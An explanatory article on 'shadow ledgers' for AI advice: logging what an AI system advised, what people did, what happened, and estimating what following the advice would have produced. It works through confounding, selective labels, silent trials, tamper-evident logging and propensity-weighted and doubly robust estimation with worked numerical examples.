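# Shadow ledgers for AI advice: estimating what following it would have produced

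## What a shadow ledger records and which questions it can answer

A shadow ledger is a running record of AI advice. For each decision, it includes what the system advised, what people did, what happened, and an estimate of what would have happened if they had followed the advice. Hospitals, courts, lenders and investors can keep one alongside their ordinary work. "Shadow ledger" is not an established term. Names for the practice include "silent trial" and "shadow mode" in medicine, "paper portfolio" in investing, and "off-policy evaluation" in machine learning.

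Suppose an AI system advises a doctor to start a patient on a drug, the doctor declines, and a week later the patient is worse. We can't tell from that record whether the AI was right, because the patient might have got worse on the drug too. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, sort people into four types by what would happen to them with and without a treatment. This patient could have been "doomed", and would have worsened either way, or "preventative", and would have worsened only without the drug. The record would be the same in both cases. If the patient had recovered without the drug, they could have been "immune", and would have recovered either way, or "causative", and would have worsened only on the drug.

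Y(1) is the patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) the outcome without it, so the drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). One of the two terms is always missing because it is the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to the same case under an action that nobody took. Igelström and colleagues use the example of an umbrella, which nobody can both take and leave at home on the same occasion. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* follows Holland and Rubin in calling this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

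Researchers estimate what following the advice would have produced by studying groups of patients. To judge whether the advice was right, they would need a record of the doctor's decision, whether the doctor had seen the advice, the patient's condition at the time, and the results of similar patients who did get the drug, as well as the advice and the bad result. Even then, they could only make a claim about patients like this one, such as that the drug would have cut their risk of worsening from 40% to 25%. The advice would be good in that case, even though a quarter of the patients who followed it would still get worse.

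### The four columns

A few invented entries show what the ledger looks like in use.

| Patient | Advice | Action | Outcome | Estimated outcome under the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start the drug | Started the drug | Recovered | Recovered (observed) |
| 2 | Start the drug | Gave no drug | Worsened | 25% risk of worsening |
| 3 | Start the drug | Gave half the dose | Recovered | 20% risk of worsening |
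| 4 | Give no drug | Started the drug | Recovered | 30% risk of worsening |

For patient 1, the last column copies the outcome, because the doctor did what the AI advised. For the other patients, it holds an estimate, because what would have happened under the AI's advice can never be observed. Copying the outcome assumes that it depends on the action and not on how anyone arrived at it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption for bail hearings. It fails if a judge tells an arrestee what the algorithm recommended and this changes how the arrestee behaves.

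Adherence is how far the action matches the advice. Patient 1's doctor adhered fully, patient 3's adhered partly, and the other two did not adhere at all. An override is a decision to act against advice that the decision-maker has seen. If patient 2's doctor never opened the alert, the ledger should show neither adherence nor an override.

An override alone doesn't show whether the advice was wrong. Override rates for medication alerts can rise above 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, but either careless doctors or frequent false alarms could produce such a rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and justified clinical decisions among the reasons for overriding an alert.

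Confounding can badly distort the last column if it is filled in with results from patients whose doctors followed the advice. Confounding occurs when cases where people followed the advice differ from cases where they did not, in some way that itself affects the outcome. Suppose the AI recommends the drug for 200 patients, half of them frail, and the drug has no effect. Frail patients worsen 40% of the time and robust ones 10%. Doctors are wary of giving the drug to frail patients, so they follow the advice for 80 robust patients and 20 frail ones and decline it for the rest. Of the 100 patients who got the drug, 16 worsen, compared with 34 of the 100 who did not, so the useless drug appears to roughly halve the risk.

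If someone had recorded frailty, an analyst could compare frail patients with each other and the illusion would disappear. But people also act on things nobody writes down, such as how a patient looks on the ward.

Selective labels are a different problem, in which decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would have missed the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning in small-scale lending. When the AI would have rejected an application that a loan officer approved, the company could easily check the AI's advice, because repayment data showed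 whether the borrower defaulted. But when the AI would have approved an application that an officer rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment data to check.

When the AI advises refusing a loan that an officer granted, the ledger's last column needs no estimate of default, since a loan that nobody makes cannot default. Default is uncertain only for applicants whom the AI would have accepted and the officers rejected. These are also the cases that would show whether the AI could safely widen access to credit.

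### Three questions and three ways of deciding

People who ask whether an AI system "works" may be asking any of three questions. Would outcomes be better if someone always followed its advice? Do people make better decisions when they see the advice? Do people make outcomes better or worse when they override it?

Each question compares two of three ways of deciding, which Ben-Michael and colleagues call human-alone (people decide without the advice), human-with-AI (people see the advice and then decide) and AI-alone (the advice always takes effect). Comparing AI-alone with human-alone shows whether the advice is good if always followed. Comparing human-with-AI with human-alone shows whether seeing the advice helps. Comparing human-with-AI with AI-alone shows the value of overrides, because the two differ only when people depart from the advice.

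The answers can point in different directions. Here are two invented hospitals, with the number of patients per 100 who do badly:

| | Human-alone | Human-with-AI | AI-alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern hospital | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| Southern hospital | 20 | 16 | 25 |

At the northern hospital, the AI's advice is better than the doctors' own judgement. Showing it to them spares two patients in every 100, but their overrides prevent it from sparing another three. At the southern hospital, following the advice blindly would do harm, but doctors who see it do better than doctors who don't, presumably because they take the good suggestions and reject the bad. Their overrides spare nine patients in every 100. An administrator there who saw only the drop from 20 to 16 might well make the serious mistake of proposing to take the doctors out of the process.

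"Better" also needs a scale. Ben-Michael and colleagues score each way of deciding with a weighted count of its errors:

R = (share of false negatives) + ℓ × (share of false positives)

In the bail example, a false negative is the release of someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither. The weight ℓ sets how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Suppose one system makes 10 false negatives and 20 false positives per 100 cases, while another makes 14 and 10. If the two errors count equally, the second system has the lower weighted total, 24 against 30. If a false positive counts a quarter as much as a false negative (ℓ = 0.25), the first has the lower total, 15 against 16.5. The weight can't be derived from the ledger, so someone has to choose it, preferably before seeing which system it favours.

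D'Amour points out that researchers can run the AI on last year's cases to see what it would have advised, but can't have a doctor decide those cases again without the advice. This asymmetry affects how firmly a ledger can answer the three questions. Knowing how people decide alone requires cases in which they did so, and the cleanest way to get them is randomised display, which shows the advice in some cases and withholds it in others by chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that this design identifies the difference between human-with-AI and human-alone despite selective labels. For AI-alone, it gives only bounds, the lowest and highest values the data allow, because nobody carried out the advice that the humans rejected. The question about overrides also involves AI-alone, so its answer is a range too.

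### What cheaper records leave out

Organisations that use AI advice usually keep something simpler than a ledger, and what they keep tends to be missing a column or two.

An agreement rate compares the advice with the action taken and leaves out the outcome. Utah has relied on agreement rates in a pilot, begun in January 2026, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic handles renewals of existing prescriptions. In company data from before the launch, the AI's treatment plans matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Utah officials said the analysis helped inform their decision to go ahead (Medical Economics, 2026). In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and with 69% of its decisions to pass a case to a human, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.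 Such figures are useful for finding cases that deserve a second look, but they don't show how the patients fared.

Two parties can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI advice to the specialist teams that plan cancer treatment, warns that agreement "does not imply validity". It adds that teams sometimes overruled the AI for good reasons that were missing from its input, such as a patient's other illnesses. Agreement is also a poor measure of influence. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge could see it and 69.9% when the judge could not.

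An incident log records only the bad outcomes that somebody noticed and reported. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, collects reports of harm involving medical devices in a public database. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* states that these reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. An incident log would also omit the patient in the opening case, because nobody gave the drug and so it caused no incident.

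The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, about three months into Utah's pilot, there were no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence on benefits yet, because most outcome measures belong to later phases. Doctronic had also graded the cases where its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Those grades are closer to a shadow ledger, but they rate how risky a disagreement looks and don't estimate how the patient would have done if the system's advice had been followed.

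An accuracy test, the most respectable of these substitutes, compares the AI's output with the truth but doesn't measure what anyone did about it. A model might predict perfectly which patients will deteriorate and help none of them, because the doctors already knew or because no treatment changes the course. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that standard accuracy scores don't measure the effect of putting a model to use. Their example is software that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common recording of the heart's electrical activity. The true diagnosis comes from an ultrasound scan, so developers can check the software only on patients who had one. This excludes the patients no doctor thought to scan, who are the people the software could help most.

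A model's accuracy may not even carry over from old data to new patients. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) ran a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants on live cases while clinicians could not see its predictions. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, and recovered only after the team dealt with differences in the children's ages, which kidney was affected and the format of the images.

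Investors faced the same problem decades ago. A paper portfolio holds everything an investor decided to buy, as if bought at the price at that moment with no trading costs. Good stock picks on paper did not guarantee good returns once investors had to trade on them. Leinweber (2002), in *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, credits Treynor with suggesting in 1981 that investors compare the paper portfolio with the real one, and Perold with naming the difference "the implementation shortfall" in 1988.

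A regulator or hospital board deciding how much authority to give an AI system needs to know what following its advice would lead to, and test scores don't measure that. Randomised trials can measure it directly, but they are expensive. Joshi and colleagues recommend that developers first run silent trials and use off-policy evaluation to simulate, from existing records, how acting on the AI's output would affect patients.

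## What to write down before the outcome is known

Anyone who fills in a ledger after the results are known can make almost any adviser look good by interpreting vague advice as whatever turned out to be right and leaving out awkward cases. So the people keeping the ledger should write most of each entry when the advice arrives, and decide in advance how to score it.

Here is a full entry, with invented details, for patient 2 from the earlier table, whose doctor declined the drug.

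| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time of advice | 4 May, 09:12 |
| Model and prompt version | Dated model snapshot, prompt version 7, settings file |
| Inputs | The exact notes and test results sent to the model |
| Advised action | Start the drug, 5 mg a day, by 18:00 today |
| Forecast | 20% risk of worsening with the drug, 45% without |
| Seen | Doctor opened the alert at 09:20 |
| Action taken | No drug by 18:00 |
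| Reason for override | Kidneys too weak for this drug; the AI had no recent kidney test |
| Outcome measure and reading date | Intensive care or death by 11 May |
| Outcome | Worsened (filled in on 11 May) |

### What each field is for

The time of the advice shows whether it came early enough to matter. Doctors often start treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before the diagnosis is certain. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied a sepsis model from the software company Epic across 77,582 hospital stays. They measured how reliably it ranked patients who developed sepsis above patients who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The model scored 0.87 on all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on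 those made before clinicians had ordered any tests or treatment for sepsis. Some of the fall may be because the model had less information earlier, but a hospital that logged predictions without their times could have calculated only the 0.87. Advice generated later for an old case can't replace a record made at the time, because the model may have learned how the case ended. Backtests of investment advice have the same problem.

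A ledger that omits the model version may average the results of two different systems. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that offer their own AI models over the internet, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine use dated or numbered identifiers, but only five document a way to stay on one fixed snapshot, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024, but the model behind it has changed several times. An entry should therefore name the snapshot. It should also record what the user's own organisation controls. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) lists this as the prompt template, the settings that govern how varied the answers are, the sources the model can look things up in and any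 safety filters.

A model can change while its name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) check for this cheaply by sending the model the letter "x" every hour and recording the probabilities it assigns to the first word or word fragment of its reply. A lasting shift means that something has changed. Over more than four months, they tracked 189 model services and detected, for example, nine likely changes across 14 services at the provider Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The check would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. Of the services they could reach through one large gateway, 23% did. Researchers often don't report the version at all. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found it in only 35 of 131 studies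 of commercial AI tools for reading eye images.

The inputs need to be recorded verbatim, because small differences in wording can change the advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), rewriting patients' messages in a more uncertain tone could change models' recommendations while the majority view among physicians stayed the same. Models recommended too many resources after one such rewrite of a message about stomach pain, and too little care after a rewrite of one about pain on swallowing. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that changing a patient's gender or the style of the text shifted models' treatment advice more than people's.

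When advice is based on an image, the ledger needs the image file itself, because details such as its format can affect the model's output. When the kidney model in *The silent trial* failed on new patients, adjusting for the children's age and the side of the affected kidney barely helped. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85. A log entry of only "ultrasound image" would have left out the difference in format. Where privacy rules forbid keeping the full input in the ledger, Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing a redacted summary with a pointer to a more closely guarded record.

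The inputs also show what information the AI lacked. An analyst who later compares followed with unfollowed advice needs to know, for example, if the doctor could see that patient 2 was frail but the AI's inputs didn't include that.

The forecast is the AI's own prediction, not the analysts' later estimate in the ledger's last column. It should cover both the advised action and the alternative, because a warning that a patient has a 45% risk of worsening doesn't show whether the drug would help. Recording both numbers shows how much benefit the AI predicted. It also lets readers check the forecasts for the action taken. For example, if the AI forecast a 20% risk with the drug for many patients who then got it, about 20 in 100 of them should have worsened. Forecasts for the action not taken can't be checked this way.

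The log has to record whether and when the advice appeared on the user's screen. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital alert systems, some of which produced false alarms and some of which stopped alerts that should have appeared. If the log records only that the AI produced advice, a doctor who never saw it because of a display fault will appear to have rejected it. The time of viewing matters too, since a doctor who ordered the recommended drug at 09:00 and opened the alert at 09:20 agreed with the advice but didn't follow it.

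The ledger should record the action taken from orders, prescriptions or trades, because what people say they will do is a poor guide to what they do. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed overrides of alerts about dangerous drug combinations at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. In 121 of the overrides they judged appropriate, the clinician had ticked "will monitor as recommended", but the patients' charts showed monitoring in only 43 (35.5%).

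The reason for an override is the hardest field to fill well. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. For 37.7% of them the clinician selected no reason, and for another 43.3% chose "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. Clinicians typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC". Demanding a reason every time seems to produce useless answers. It might be better to ask for a proper reason in a random tenth of overrides, always with the same question, "What did you know that the AI did not?" The answers would help analysts find confounding.

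### Making free-text advice scoreable

Some advice from language models contains nothing that anyone could follow. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) grades replies from 0 to 3 by whether they advance what the user asked for. A reply scores 1 if it acknowledges the goal but offers only phrases like "there are many factors to consider", 2 if someone following it would make partial progress, and 3 if a reasonable person could act on it. A scale like this would work as a ledger's first filter. Nobody can follow or override a reply that scores 0 or 1, but the ledger should still record it as "no actionable advice". Otherwise, a system that hedges on every hard case will be judged only on the easy ones.

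The next step is to pin down the details, since a ledger needs advice that contains values from the case at hand. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026), which rates advice to businesses, gives high marks for actionability when a recommendation has a clear owner and a deadline. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a study of AI models that advise other AI models, separates generic directives, such as "Select every required option before buying," from "instantiated" ones that contain case-specific values, such as an instruction to click the button for size XX-large first.

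Suppose an investor has $1 million, 40% of it in a technology fund, and an AI system writes, "Valuations look stretched, so consider reducing exposure." An investor who considers it and does nothing has literally followed this advice, so the ledger entry has to specify what counts as following it.

| Left open | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exposure to what? | The technology fund |
| How much less? | Sell $100,000, taking the fund from 40% to 30% of the portfolio |
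| By when? | Close of trading on 5 March |
| Where does the money go? | A short-term government bond fund |
| Compared with what? | Keeping all $400,000 in the technology fund |
| How and when to score it? | Value of the whole portfolio on 4 June, after trading costs |

If the technology fund falls 8% by 4 June and the bond fund returns 1%, following the advice would have turned the $100,000 into $101,000 instead of $92,000, which is $9,000 more before trading costs. If the technology fund rises 5% instead, following the advice would have cost $4,000. Selling only $50,000 would halve both figures, and moving the reading date by a month could turn a gain into a loss, so someone has to fix the quantity and the dates before the prices are known.

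The best source for the missing details is the AI, which can be prompted to complete the form, including the two forecasts, along with its prose. But a model that has to name a sum may give different advice from one that can hedge, so the user should see the completed form as well. Otherwise the ledger would measure adherence to a form the user never read.

If the AI only produces prose, two people can separately record what action it recommends, using the advice alone and without knowing what happened next. If they disagree about the basic action, the advice was probably too vague to score. When the advice gives no quantity, they can apply a fixed rule, such as reading "reduce" as selling a quarter of the holding. The rule is crude, but it applies equally to advice that turned out well or badly.

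In medicine, a simpler solution is often to ask the same few narrow questions every time. *Sense and Sensitivity* compares models with clinicians on three fixed decisions, labelled "manage", "visit" and "resource", so a long reply to a patient can be reduced to three answers that are easy to count.

### Rules to fix in advance

A ledger can mislead even if each entry is sound, because its keepers might choose the scoring rules after they know the outcomes. Abraham and Bucknall faced a similar risk when they graded companies on openness. They finished their questions and scoring guide before they scored any company, and published them unchanged. One author did the scoring, and the other then checked whether the evidence justified each mark. A ledger's keepers can do the same with a page or two of rules.

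**What counts as following.** The rule for what counts as following advice should name the action and a time limit, and define partial adherence. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and put off another 14.6% until the next visit. The most common reason for overriding was "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". A doctor who repeats the measurement and prescribes the drug a week later has arguably followed the advice late. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) examined hospital alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Judging by the title, adherence would look much better if extra monitoring counted as following the alert than if only a change of treatment did.

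**Which cases to include.** The safest rule is to include every case in which the AI produced advice, whether or not anyone saw it, plus a random sample of cases in which it produced none, to catch advice it should have given. Slight and colleagues drew their sample from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. That is a sensible way to look for bad overrides, but a ledger built this way would misrepresent the hospital as a whole.

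**How long to wait.** The right delay depends on the decision. When Slight and colleagues checked whether monitoring had taken place, they allowed three days for a methotrexate test, two weeks for digoxin and 12 weeks for creatine kinase, a marker of muscle damage. Health outcomes take longer. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* reviewed 31 randomised trials, and the 27 that stated a follow-up period had a median of six months, ranging from two weeks to two years. A short wait misses late harms, but after two years the hospital may well have replaced the model. One option is to set two dates for checking the outcome and to record beforehand which result will count.

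A common way to lock the entries is a hash chain. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of text, and changing even one letter produces a different string. The software computes each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and recomputing it breaks the link to entry 41. An auditor can find the tampering by recalculating the chain from the start. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) built such a ledger and found that it added tens of microseconds per entry and detected every alteration in 2,000 randomised tests.

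Someone who controls the whole file can still rebuild the whole chain or cut off its last few entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring the record with an external timestamping service, so that an outside party holds proof of what the chain looked like on a given day. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) goes further, with a design that also lets outsiders verify that the approved model, scoring guide and prompt were in use and that the AI evaluated the file the applicant submitted. Honest mistakes should be corrected by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. None of these measures ensures that an entry is true or settles who should hold the ledger.

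### Starting in silent mode

The natural first stage is silent mode, in which the AI runs on live cases and the ledger logs its advice without showing it to the people making the decisions. The kidney model's trial, for instance, ran from August to December 2020, and a separate research team recorded the predictions. Silent mode is an easy way to test whether the inputs arrive on time, whether the advice is specific enough to code and whether anyone can collect the outcomes. It also produces a record of how people decide without the AI, which is harder to get once they have started using it.

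McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, note that hospitals can use the silent period to choose the risk level at which the AI raises an alert and to check that it is fair to local groups of patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats silent evaluation as a formal stage between development and live use. Under the guide, an ethics board decides whether the system counts as a medical device, and the team must document how the system performs on unusual inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before it moves to the next stage.

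*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in Nature Health in 2026, screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that qualified. These trials differed widely in what they called the method, why they used it and what they reported. They overwhelmingly reported technical measures of accuracy. Far fewer checked the AI's outputs against a clinical ground truth established on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. They also reported relatively little about how staff would work with the tool. Most of these trials would therefore supply a ledger with forecasts and a score, but little that a hospital could use to judge whether the advice was worth following. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, also describes the evidence from this stage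 as "conceptually unsettled".

Some of the review's authors belong to CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international project led by the ethicist Melissa McCradden. It grew out of McCradden's time at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, where silent trials ruled out so many models that McCradden calls them the "algorithm graveyard" in the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *Project CANAIRI*. The project proposes to rename them "translational trials" and to assess not only accuracy but also how people use the tool, what it costs, and its legal and ethical consequences. No formal guidelines exist, so the project plans to survey experts and agree on guidance for hospitals. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), McCradden would ultimately like silent trials to become a mandatory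 step in adopting medical AI.

The case for making silent trials mandatory is strong where the worry is that a model will fail in a new hospital, as the kidney model did. But even a wider silent trial can't show how people respond to the advice, because nobody sees it. Doctors might ignore the advice, follow it too readily or learn to pick out the good suggestions. Interviews about what they would do are a weak substitute, because Slight and colleagues found that clinicians often did not do what they had said they would. Running the AI silently alongside live use helps with this, as when Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, kept it running in the background for clinicians who could not see its advice.

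Silent mode also can't show what the unfollowed advice would have done, because when the model and the surgeons disagree, the recorded outcome follows the surgeons' decision. The kidney model was meant to distinguish infants who would need surgery from those who would recover without it, and the research team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation. If surgeons sometimes operated on children who would have recovered anyway, a model that predicted those operations would have scored better than one that correctly advised against them.

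## Estimating the result of unfollowed advice from ordinary records

Most organisations that use an AI system show its advice to everyone and randomise nothing. The ledger then contains cases where people followed the advice and cases where they did not. Judging the advice by comparing how the two groups fared can mislead, because people chose when to follow it.

*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) makes this comparison for a hospital's written protocol, which raises the same problem as advice from an AI. Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat it first with the drug norepinephrine and may then add a second, vasopressin. The protocol was to add vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and not before. Staff followed it for 98 of 155 patients. Of those 98,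 30.6% died in hospital, compared with 52.6% of the other 57.

Ignoring the protocol may not have caused the 22 extra deaths per 100 patients. Patients who never needed much norepinephrine, and so never got vasopressin, counted as cases where staff followed the protocol. The study's figures imply that they made up at least 63 of the 98 such cases, and they were probably less sick from the start. The odds of death were about 2.5 times as high without adherence, and adjusting for organ failure, heart disease and other recorded differences only lowered that to 2.27 times (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 4.85). De Nadal warns that unrecorded differences could still explain the gap, and so could timing. For example, a patient who reaches the threshold and dies before anyone can start the drug may count as a case where staff did not follow the protocol.

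### Comparing like with like

Suppose an AI system recommends a drug for 800 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill. Doctors see the advice every time and follow it for half the patients.

| Patients | Followed | Bad outcomes | Not followed | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 15 (5%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Severe | 100 | 30 (30%) | 300 | 120 (40%) |
| All | 400 | 45 (11.25%) | 400 | 130 (32.5%) |

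The drug cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 5 percentage points for mild patients and 10 for severe ones. The bottom row shows a 21-point difference, but most of that is confounding, since three-quarters of the patients who got the drug were mild and three-quarters of those who didn't were severe.

To remove this distortion, the analyst takes the risk within each severity group and averages it over all 800 patients:

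Always following: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

Never following: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

Of the 800 patients, 175 (21.9%) had bad outcomes. If doctors had always followed the advice, about 140 would have, or 35 fewer. The entire reduction comes from the 400 patients whose doctors declined the drug. Of those 400, 130 had bad outcomes, compared with about 95 if they had all received the drug.

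We can judge the overrides by comparing 17.5% for AI-alone with 21.9% for human-with-AI, which shows that they did harm in this hospital. The 25% is not an estimate for human-alone, because doctors who had never seen the advice might have prescribed the drug to many of these patients anyway.

The analyst should adjust only for facts settled before the decision. For instance, adjusting for blood pressure measured an hour after the drug is given could hide some of the benefit, because the drug may work by raising blood pressure.

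The analyst can also use facts the AI never had. *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* (Coston, 2021) gives the example of a child welfare hotline. The person screening a call hears the allegations, which software can't process in time to advise on the case, but the agency has them on file afterwards. Coston tested three ways of predicting outcomes on more than 30,000 calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The two methods that adjusted for the allegations and for race, neither of which the prediction tool would use, had lower estimated errors than the one that ignored them. If a doctor's reason for an override points to such a fact, the analyst needs to look it up for the cases where doctors followed the advice too.

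### Weighting the cases that people followed

Averaging by hand works when severity is the only factor to adjust for, but real records contain dozens of relevant factors, and hardly any two patients match on all of them. Inverse propensity weighting reduces these factors to one number, the propensity π(X), which is the probability that people follow the advice in a case with recorded characteristics X. Each followed case gets a weight of 1/π(X), so that it also represents similar cases where people didn't follow the advice.

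In the example, doctors followed the advice for three-quarters of mild patients and a quarter of severe ones. Each mild patient who got the drug therefore has a weight of 4/3, and each severe patient a weight of 4. The 300 mild patients now represent 400, as do the 100 severe ones. The weighted number of bad outcomes is

15 × 4/3 + 30 × 4 = 20 + 120 = 140

and 140 out of 800 is 17.5%, the same as before.

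The weights make the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on 100 severe patients. The effective sample size shows roughly how much information is left:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = 800² ÷ (300 × (4/3)² + 100 × 4²) = 300

So the 400 followed cases are worth about as much as 300 cases with equal weights.

That is a modest loss, but it grows quickly as followed cases become rare. If doctors had followed the advice for only 4 of the 400 severe patients, each of the four would have a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall to 16. One more bad outcome among them would raise the estimate by 12.5 percentage points. If doctors never gave the drug to severe patients, the propensity would be zero and the weight would be undefined. The method therefore needs overlap, meaning some chance that the doctor follows the advice for every kind of patient.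 Estimating the result of never following the advice requires some chance that the doctor does not follow it.

Analysts often cap large weights to keep a few cases from dominating the estimate. Capping the weights at 2 in the original example would raise the effective sample size from 300 to 386, but it would also lower the estimate from 17.5% to 13.3%, most of the way back to the misleading 11.25%. An audit should therefore report the effective sample size, the largest weight and the number of cases capped. For patients with no overlap at all, it is better to leave the estimate blank.

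### Modelling the outcome as well

Another approach is to predict outcomes directly. The analyst uses the cases where people followed the advice to fit a model, μ(X), which predicts the expected outcome under the advice for a case with characteristics X. Averaging its predictions over all cases estimates the result of always following the advice. In the example, the model would predict a 5% risk for mild patients and a 30% risk for severe ones, which again average to 17.5%. Each prediction also fills in that case's entry in the ledger's last column.

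An outcome model is dangerous where there is no overlap, because it still produces a number. If no severe patient ever got the drug, a model trained on mild patients might well predict a 5% risk for the severe ones, with no sign in the output that this was a guess.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. With A = 1 if people followed the advice and 0 if they did not, Y for the outcome, and n for the number of cases, it is

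(1/n) × Σ [ μ(X) + (A / π(X)) × (Y − μ(X)) ]

The first term is the outcome model's prediction for each case. The second uses the cases where the advice was followed, weighted as before, to correct the model's errors. Coston describes this as having two chances to get the estimate right, because it works if either the outcome model or the model used for the weights is correct.

Suppose the outcome model is poor and predicts a 10% risk for everyone. It predicts 30 bad outcomes among the 300 mild patients who got the drug, but there were 15, so the weighted correction is −15 × 4/3 = −20. It predicts 10 among the 100 severe patients who got the drug, but there were 30, so the correction is 20 × 4 = +80. The total correction is 60 out of 800, or 7.5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 10% to the correct 17.5%. If the outcome model is right and the propensities are wrong, the errors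 within each group sum to zero, so the estimate is still 17.5%. If both are wrong, with a 10% risk and a 50% propensity for everyone, the estimate is 11.25%, the same as the naive estimate.

In Coston's simulations, the doubly robust method did best whenever there was confounding. On the hotline data it did about as well as outcome modelling alone, so the extra work doesn't always help.

Both approaches also assume that the decision in one case doesn't affect the outcome of another. This assumption would fail if following the advice for one patient took up the last intensive care bed. Finally, they assume that the records include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, which is usually the weakest assumption.

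### If severity was never recorded

Suppose the hospital in the example didn't record severity. The analyst would see only the bottom row of the table, and weighting, outcome modelling and the doubly robust estimator would all give 11.25% for always following the advice. Even with 80,000 patients, the analyst would get the same wrong answer, with a narrower confidence interval. Analysts can sometimes correct for an unrecorded factor, for example by comparing similar cases that happened to go to stricter and more lenient decision-makers, but often no such comparison is available.

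The analyst can still use a sensitivity analysis to work out how much a missing factor would change the answer. The 400 patients who got the drug had an 11.25% risk, and the other 400 would have had a risk of q on the drug. Always following the advice would have led to bad outcomes in (11.25% + q)/2 of all patients.

| Assumed q | How it compares | Result of always following |
|---|---|---|
| 11.25% | Same risk as the patients who got the drug | 11.25% |
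| 16.9% | 1.5 times their risk | 14.1% |
| 23.75% | 2.1 times their risk (the true value here) | 17.5% |
| 32.5% | 2.9 times their risk (the drug does nothing for the other patients) | 21.9% |

The analyst could report that always following the advice would have beaten what actually happened unless the untreated patients, if given the drug, would have had at least 2.9 times the risk of the treated patients. Doctors can judge whether a ratio that high is plausible. If the analyst assumes nothing about q, the bounds run from 5.6% to 55.6%, which is too wide to be much use here.

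Medical studies often report a single number instead, the E-value, which the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It is the smallest strength a missing factor would need, in its links with both the decision and the outcome, to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

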